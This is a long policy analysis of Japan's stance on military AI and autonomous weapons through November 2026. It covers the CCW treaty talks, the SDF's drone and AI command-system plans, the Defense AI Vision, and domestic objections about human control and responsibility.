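Japan has put more effort into agreements that states can join without ratifying them. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea hosted the second summit in 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026.

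Governments that endorse the declaration pledge to review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train operators, test systems, and be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. The REAIM documents set out broader principles, such as that international law applies to military AI and that people remain responsible for it. Neither initiative includes inspections or penalties.

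These promises add little to Japan's rules for weapons development, where the 2025 Guideline already applies. Unlike the Guideline, they also cover decision-support software and systems already in use.

Japan (2025) gave its views on military AI other than LAWS in a four-page paper of 11 April, written in response to another General Assembly request. Japan "strongly supports" the outcomes of the REAIM summits and the Political Declaration and wants more states to join. It endorses the principles that existing international law applies throughout the life cycle of AI, that forces should use AI responsibly, and that humans remain accountable for the effects. The paper repeats the 2024 Basic Policy on human control, again without saying how much involvement is enough.

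The paper discusses risk more openly than the Basic Policy did and accepts that military AI can cause escalation and lower the threshold for conflict. It is more specific about nuclear weapons than about conventional ones. Japan welcomed the 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France to keep human control over every action critical to a decision on nuclear use, and called on the other nuclear-armed states to do the same.

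The firmest commitments in it are modest. The Ministry of Defense will work to reduce bias and misuse, using the government's guidelines for business as a reference, and Japan will help other countries build expertise. Japan also calls transparency an important way to build confidence between states, but the Guideline does little for transparency because it does not require the ministry to publish its reviews. Japan warned that discussions that single out particular AI technologies as a problem could have a "chilling effect" on civilian innovation.

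It has become harder to argue for voluntary rules on the grounds that the leading military powers will accept them. In 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that provided for little more than a three-day exchange of views, after supporting a similar one in 2024. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States said the resolution risked starting a move toward global governance of the technology. Russia and North Korea also voted against it.

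### What the experts agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's members told the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the work and revised a draft, known as the rolling text, from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

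The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. The elements describe LAWS much as Japan does, but they explicitly exclude systems where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment of attack.

This description fairly clearly settles two of the cases that the ministry's Guideline leaves to its reviewers. It excludes a drone whose operator approves each strike. It covers a munition that an officer launches toward an area and that then finds its own target, because the officer has chosen neither the particular target nor the moment. As a LAWS, the munition is subject to the measures in the elements, but that classification does not make it illegal.

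Those measures include the responsible chain of command and the limits on targets and operations that Japan had supported in 2024. States should also be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible, and should guard against automation bias and bias in data and models. Responsibility for using the weapon "cannot be transferred to machines", in 日本時事新聞's Japanese version of the text.

The elements lack agreed prohibitions. The ICRC complained that the experts had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. It wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behavior users cannot predict, and said that the ban on unpredictable weapons had been dropped from the final text despite wide support. Japan's 2024 submission had called better predictability "a prerequisite for an appropriate level of human judgment", so Japan would find it hard to object to that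 ban in principle. If the ICRC is right, the elements also omit the ban Japan had proposed on fully autonomous lethal weapons.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the elements. In a video message, Guterres urged them toward a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

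The United States had proposed a non-binding document on 4 November. It argued that states could apply such a document without waiting for ratification and update it as technology changed. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The experts would finish a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the next review conference in 2031.

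Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol quickly. Their paper of 13 November proposed 25 days of meetings in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. They argued that the remaining disagreements belonged in the negotiations and did not justify another round of discussion. Another proposal in the conference papers would have allowed until 2028, with 15 days of meetings a year.

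The conference endorsed the elements and gave the experts until 2028 to write an instrument, again without prejudging its nature. The experts will meet for ten days a year, as the United States had suggested. The word "negotiate" does not appear in the decision. The experts are to recommend, by consensus, what legal form the text should take, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. Their next session begins on 1 March 2027.

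The new mandate is some progress because it covers a complete text, while the previous one covered only elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker result to opposition from arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

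Japan attended, but 日本時事新聞 could not confirm what Japan said from the documents published by 23 November. The newspaper therefore cites the May 2024 paper as the most recent full statement of Japan's position on a treaty, though it predates both the agreed elements and the American proposal. The outcome suits that position reasonably well because the talks stay in the CCW, continue by consensus and include the major powers.

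### Campaigners, Komeito and the polls

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of organisations, is campaigning for a binding treaty and wants Japan to support negotiating one. AAR Japan, the aid group that recorded the 2016 visit to Tokyo, helped lead the coalition from its early years. Another member is Soka Gakkai International, the global body of the Buddhist movement whose Japanese members are the main supporters of the Komeito party. Japan already says it will not build fully autonomous lethal weapons, so the coalition is mostly demanding that it accept that limit as a legal duty and help impose it on others, although many advocates also want wider restrictions.

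The coalition's members argue that a treaty is urgent. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the Review Conference that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to fast-moving military technology. Activists say that forces have already used drones that strike targets independently in a few instances, and they want rules before such use becomes common.

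Komeito was the campaign's most plausible way to influence the government, but it had asked for less than the campaign wanted. In March 2019 it requested a political declaration or code of conduct without legal force. Japan's later support for the Political Declaration and REAIM partly meets that request, though neither initiative deals specifically with LAWS. Until Komeito left the ruling coalition in October 2025, it could delay a cabinet decision on security policy until the Liberal Democratic Party met some of its concerns. The government no longer needs its consent, though Komeito can still question ministers and propose resolutions.

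Campaigners also cite public opinion. In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos, working for the campaign, asked nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, including Japan, about the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. Across all the countries, 62 percent were opposed and 21 percent were in favor. That average is weak evidence of opinion in Japan, and Ipsos took the poll before the war in Ukraine made armed drones familiar.

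The question's wording further limits what the poll shows. Ipsos described weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and contrasted them with drones for which people make those choices. Someone who opposed the weapons in the question might accept a drone whose operator approves every strike, or a ship's gun that fires at missiles under supervision. Both are closer to what the Japanese government says it wants. Ipsos also did not ask people to choose between a treaty and voluntary rules.

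### Would a treaty bind Japan and not its neighbors?

The government's main argument against pressing for a treaty, unchanged since its 2024 paper, is that rules work only if the states with advanced technology accept them. 日本時事新聞 finds this reasonable because Russia and North Korea opposed the resolution in October and China abstained, so a protocol might restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbors'. But the newspaper thinks the government should tell the public before March whether it still holds its 2024 position and which countries it thinks must accept the rules.

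Advocates reply that consensus gives those same powers a veto. The Review Conference is good evidence for their view. Most states that spoke there favored negotiations, but the members failed to agree on them or even to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure. If Japan accepts only rules that Russia and the United States also accept, either country can prevent Japan from having any. Russia told the First Committee in 2023 that it opposed any binding instrument on these weapons, according to United Nations records.

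Consensus would not guarantee restraint by Japan's neighbors either. North Korea is not a member of the CCW, so a protocol that every member accepted would still not bind it. A voluntary declaration would restrain China or Russia only as far as they chose to follow it. China's position is more uncertain. Its 2024 submission proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons on the model of the CCW's blinding-laser protocol, which has 111 parties. But it also insisted on consensus and warned that general restrictions could weaken legitimate defense.

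The strength of the government's argument depends on what a treaty would forbid. A ban limited to lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement would take away nothing Japan says it wants. Japan has already renounced these weapons without waiting for its neighbors. A treaty would make the renunciation harder to reverse, which could matter to a government that gave the state of the technology as its reason for refusing, but wanting to keep the option open is a different policy from having no intention of using it.

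The argument is stronger against a wider treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could rule out munitions that search for troops landing on an island, though it would still allow those that search for ships or aircraft. Strict limits on unpredictable systems might affect much of what machine learning offers. In either case, Japan would give up weapons that an opponent could keep, a real loss for a country short of soldiers.

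Japan has accepted such a loss before. It joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, although China, Russia, North Korea and the United States stayed out of both. South Korea also refused to join them because of the situation on its peninsula. The precedent is weaker now because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine treaty in 2025 and 2026 for fear of Russia. Autonomous weapons may also matter more to Japan's defense than mines did. Still, Japan joined both treaties without these neighbors, so the government would need to explain why the military loss is greater this time.

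## Drones, AI command systems and the dispute in Japan, 2025 to November 2026

The Ministry of Defense was planning its purchases while diplomats discussed rules in Geneva. According to a ministry briefing of March 2026, a headquarters led by Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi first met on 24 October 2025 to prepare the revision of the three security documents: the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program. The cabinet adopted the current versions in December 2022 and plans to revise them by the end of 2026.

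### What the SDF is buying and developing

SHIELD (Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense) is a plan to defend the coast in layers with unmanned craft. In its March briefing *防衛力の変革の方向性②* (2026), the ministry allotted it 100.1 billion yen for fiscal 2026, about 1 percent of the defense budget, and promised to have it in place during fiscal 2027. The craft will gather information, locate targets, attack and support other units. The ministry's model is Ukraine, which has used cheap drones and boats to destroy Russian warships and bombers. Army Recognition's *Japan FY2026 Defense Budget Positions SHIELD Drones as Core Pillar* interprets the plan as a way to exhaust an attacker's means of striking the southwestern islands, the chain between Kyushu and Taiwan, without depending on a few expensive ships and aircraft.

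The ministry also wants software that combines data from every service's sensors, predicts how a battle may develop, and proposes when and how to use force. In its August request for the fiscal 2027 budget, the Ministry of Defense (2026) listed AI first among nine priorities, followed by unmanned craft and long-range missiles. The request covers decision support for the joint command, which directs all three services, and a target-selection system that builds on existing foreign technology. An advisory panel, the Defense Science and Technology Board (2026), had urged the ministry in April to speed up, noting that the United States already plans its missions around AI. The panel's report does not represent the ministry's official view.

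The ministry is developing systems as well as buying them. Work on the combat-support boat and the AI for unmanned aircraft began before the 2025 Guideline. The ministry also lists a long-endurance underwater vehicle, which it worked on from fiscal 2019 to 2024, and a system of ground vehicles, scheduled for 2025 to 2027.

The revised Defense Buildup Program could far exceed all of this in scale. In September the Chinese state broadcaster's CCTV News (2026), citing several unnamed people involved, reported a draft under which Japan would buy about 52,000 unmanned systems between fiscal 2027 and 2031. The draft lists about 10,000 long-range drones for attacking targets on land, 1,300 for attacking ships and 7,500 for surveillance, along with 1,200 ground vehicles, 200 underwater craft and more than 30 boats. These add up to only about 20,000, and CCTV does not account for the rest. It put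 the cost of AI and unmanned systems at roughly 7 trillion yen, six times the amount in the current program.

These figures need caution because China is the main country Japan is arming against and the ministry has not confirmed them. The ministry's budget request leaves out amounts for projects that depend on the revision. Planned spending may also shrink. Kyodo News reported in late November that the government was preparing to hold five-year defense spending to just under 60 trillion yen, compared with the 70 to 80 trillion the ministry had estimated, according to the journalist 小島 (2026), in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか*.

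### Who finds, chooses and approves a target

In a SHIELD operation, a surveillance drone might find a landing ship and pass its position to a unit that launches attack drones. In its March briefing, the ministry does not explain whether an attack drone could choose among several ships on its own or an operator would approve each strike. The ministry does say that if the network fails, units at the front will continue operations with "edge AI", which runs on local equipment without a connection to headquarters. This could mean that a drone flies home, or that it completes an attack without an operator, who cannot approve or cancel a strike over a broken link.

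According to the same briefing, Ukrainian developers trained AI on the weak points of the aircraft they meant to attack, and the drones then selected autonomously which to hit first and where. The ministry presents this as an example of decisions faster and more accurate than humans can normally make. It does not commit the SDF to doing the same, but a drone with that autonomy would raise the question, unresolved in the Guideline's test A-2, of whether an officer's decision to launch counts as enough human judgment.

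With the command software, sensors find possible targets, AI proposes the means and timing of an attack, and a commander decides. The ministry has not disclosed how many options the commander would see, how long the commander would have to consider them, or whether one approval could cover a whole list of targets. It has also given few details of the target-selection system. The 2025 Guideline covers development but not purchases, and because this system builds on a foreign product, it is unclear which the ministry would consider it to be.

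A review of the combat-support boat alone could miss the software with the greater influence on an attack. CCTV's account of the draft lists missile launch among the uses of the new surface boats. If the combat-support boat also carried missiles, its target might be beyond the range of its own sensors. The boat's AI might then only steer, while the command software recommended what to hit.

### The case for rapid adoption

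Koizumi, a Liberal Democratic Party politician, has made the case most prominently, starting with recruitment. At a Tokyo conference on 23 October 2026, he said that the SDF would lose about 40,000 people by 2035 and 90,000 by 2045, according to 观察者网 (2026), a Chinese news site that drew partly on Nikkei Asia. The SDF had about 220,000 people in uniform in 2025, so a loss of 90,000 would be about two-fifths of the force. In *Transformation of Defense Capabilities* (2026), a briefing of 8 June, Japan's Ministry of Defense called a reduction "unavoidable". Koizumi told the reform headquarters that AI should take over routine work so that people can do the tasks that need them.

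Drones do not necessarily reduce the number of personnel a force needs, however. Keishi Ono (小野, 2026), a researcher at the ministry's National Institute for Defense Studies, noted in a lecture that each drone still needs its own operator. A force that replaces one patrol aircraft with twenty such drones may need more people, though it will put fewer of them in danger. The large savings in personnel come when one person can oversee many drones, but careful approval of every strike is then hard. The recruitment argument is therefore strongest for supervised autonomy and fairly weak for drones that an operator flies by hand.

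The argument about drone numbers draws on the war in Ukraine. Ono cites estimates that Ukraine made 5,000 drones in 2022, 2.2 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, and planned 7 million for 2026. Russia made 3 to 4 million in 2025. By comparison, even 52,000 systems over five years would be a small stock, and Japan would need factories that could expand production quickly in a war. Koizumi complained in October that a Japanese drone company had to seek foreign investment because domestic lenders disliked its reliance on defense contracts. Robson and Kusumoto (2026) reported in Stars and Stripes that the cabinet, in its August defense white paper, promised closer partnerships with technology companies and startups.

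Advocates also want the SDF to keep pace with the United States. On 4 September the ministry published conclusions from its study of the war between Iran and the US and Israel. It found that American forces had used AI to select targets and means of attack, which sped up their decisions and made operations much more efficient. The ministry concluded that the SDF must keep up with that speed, and it will use the analysis to revise the three documents, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use*.

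An ally that takes an hour to agree on a target could delay a joint defense against missiles that arrive in minutes. But the speed of American targeting is weak evidence that it was accurate, and Jiji's summary contains no findings on civilian casualties. The ministry also observed that Iran responded with large numbers of drones and closed the Strait of Hormuz. Fast targeting therefore did not prevent a weaker opponent from doing serious harm. Japan expects to be the defender, so it may learn as much from Iran's methods as from America's.

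### The Defense AI Vision

Koizumi announced on 15 November that the ministry would replace its two-year-old AI policy. He said AI changes rapidly and the ministry would "not hesitate to make a necessary revision", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov* (2026). The ministry published the Defense AI Vision on 27 November. 日本時事新聞 lists the Vision's five principles and the measures under each.

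| Principle | Main measures |
|---|---|
| 1. Humans hold judgment and responsibility | People set the AI's purpose and authority, supervise it and can intervene |
| 2. Responsible use under law and rules | Research, development and operation comply with humanitarian and domestic law |
| 3. Safety, reliability, transparency and accountability | Staff test AI before use, monitor it in service and can restore an earlier version |
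| 4. Lasting and independent access to technology and data | The ministry can update, stop or replace a supplier's product |
| 5. Rapid adoption and improvement, starting from the mission | Units start from what a mission needs and keep improving the AI |

The third principle addresses a weakness of the 2025 Guideline, whose last technical review comes before a weapon enters service. The ministry now accepts that an AI system's performance can change afterward, and it wants systems reassessed periodically and checked at each update. It also wants investigators to be able to trace the data and processing behind a decision, where technically possible and reasonable.

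To counter automation bias, the ministry will train users and supervisors to compare the AI's proposals with other information and their own expertise. In command systems, it wants officers to see, as far as possible, the assumptions, sources, confidence and limits of each proposal. This is more specific than anything in the 2024 Basic Policy, but it helps only if officers have time to check the proposals.

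The ministry repeated that Japan does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons without human involvement. It did not define what counts as human involvement, so it is still unclear whether this policy rules out a munition that searches an area for its own target.

The passage on human control can be read in two ways. One is that the rule is now stricter. The Straits Times emphasises that the 2024 policy required only human involvement, while the Vision states that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". A clerk who presses a button is involved, but command and responsibility imply having authority over what the machine does and answering for the result. The ministry also said that it does not want a command system in which AI makes the decisions.

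However, 日本時事新聞 reports that the Vision's description of daily practice goes beyond having people merely confirm AI outputs. The ministry wants them instead to set the AI's purpose and authority, supervise it according to its use and risk, and intervene when necessary. For weapons, this resembles a change from approving each attack to supervising the weapon. The officer who set the limits would still be responsible, but might never have seen the target.

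Suppose an officer orders twenty drones to attack landing craft within a ten-kilometer stretch of sea for thirty minutes, while one operator watches them. This fits the new description well, because the officer has set the purpose and authority, the operator supervises and can recall the drones, and both belong to a chain of command. It also meets the first principle's requirement that people make the decisions, if the order to attack any landing craft in the area counts as the decision. But if each choice of target is a separate decision, the operator would have to make twenty in half an hour, perhaps several at once.

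The second reading does not necessarily mean weaker control. An operator who approves a stream of targets with a glance at each may exercise less judgment than an officer who chooses a narrow area where civilians are unlikely to be. The passage also covers software agents that draft documents or order spare parts, where checking every output would defeat the purpose of using them. The ministry therefore may not have written it mainly for weapons, but it makes no exception for weapons. The firmer wording is clearer about who is responsible for an attack than about how closely anyone must control it. The ministry left it to an implementation plan to specify which missions and stages require human supervision, and it gave no date for that plan.

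### The objections and the government's replies

The Japanese Communist Party has raised the constitutional objection most directly. According to CCTV News, its lawmaker Mikishi Daimon argues that Japan's exclusively defense-oriented policy would not bind the AI system the government plans to buy, so the system could lead to a first strike. 中国网 (2026), a Chinese state website, also reported criticism in Japanese media that military AI might violate the policy.

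The government answers that Japan will not attack first. Koizumi repeated this in October, describing the aim as deterrence by denial, which means being able to defeat an attack so that an enemy does not attempt one. The policy binds the commanders who use the software, so it does not need to bind the AI itself. But a stronger version of Daimon's worry concerns how Japan decides that an attack has begun. Japanese governments have long held that an armed attack can begin before the first missile lands, once the enemy has started to carry it out. Software that combines satellite images and radio signals could strongly influence that judgment, and a false alarm could lead Japan to strike first while believing it was responding to an attack. The risk grows if the SDF acquires thousands of long-range attack drones, and the ministry's budget request already includes unmanned craft for counterstrikes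 on enemy territory. Keeping a person in charge reduces this risk only if that person has evidence independent of the AI's warning.

Critics in Japan also fear that AI will mistake friends for enemies and civilians for fighters. Meng Mingming of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences claims that an American system Japan intends to buy caused the mistaken bombing of a school in Iran. The CCTV News report offers no evidence that AI chose the target, so the claim is weak evidence about the system. The government points to its legal review of new weapons and, since November, to the testing and monitoring in the Vision. These procedures are sensible, but the ministry has not published error rates or said what rate it would accept. The danger also varies with the weapon. Landing ships approaching a Japanese island are easy to recognize, and the SDF could warn civilian vessels away. A drone flying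 hundreds of kilometers to strike a vehicle on land may encounter buses and ambulances.

Responsibility is harder to settle with a general statement. A 2025 article published by CISTEC, a Japanese center for export-control information, explained that legal and ethical responsibility becomes a serious problem if AI decides on and carries out an attack that goes wrong. The ministry replies that people always bear the responsibility. This rules out blaming the machine but does not identify which person is responsible. In the example of the twenty drones, it could be the officer who chose the area, the operator who failed to intervene, or the official who approved a faulty software update. The Vision's records would help investigators find out what happened, but a commander would still need to know before the attack which of these people has the duty to stop it.

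Some people who otherwise favor military AI worry about depending on the United States. 小島 doubts that the ministry can easily avoid relying on particular suppliers when American companies dominate the field. The ministry answers that it can be independent without making everything in Japan. It wants to keep enough expertise at home to evaluate and replace foreign products, and to confirm that it can move its data elsewhere when a contract ends. The Chinese outlet 看看新闻 (2026), citing a Yomiuri report of 10 August, says the government is also considering using Japanese-made AI as the core of the SDF's central command system, combined with foreign AI.

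A Japanese core would reduce the risk that a foreign company or government could disable the whole system. But the ministry's other aims favor American products, because matching US decision speed is easiest with shared data and compatible software, and the planned target-selection system already starts from foreign technology. 小島 suspects that the ministry assumes it will use American models and mainly wants to keep the power to switch or stop them. But switching takes time, and a right to move data at the end of a contract would be little help if a supplier restricted its software in the first week of a war.
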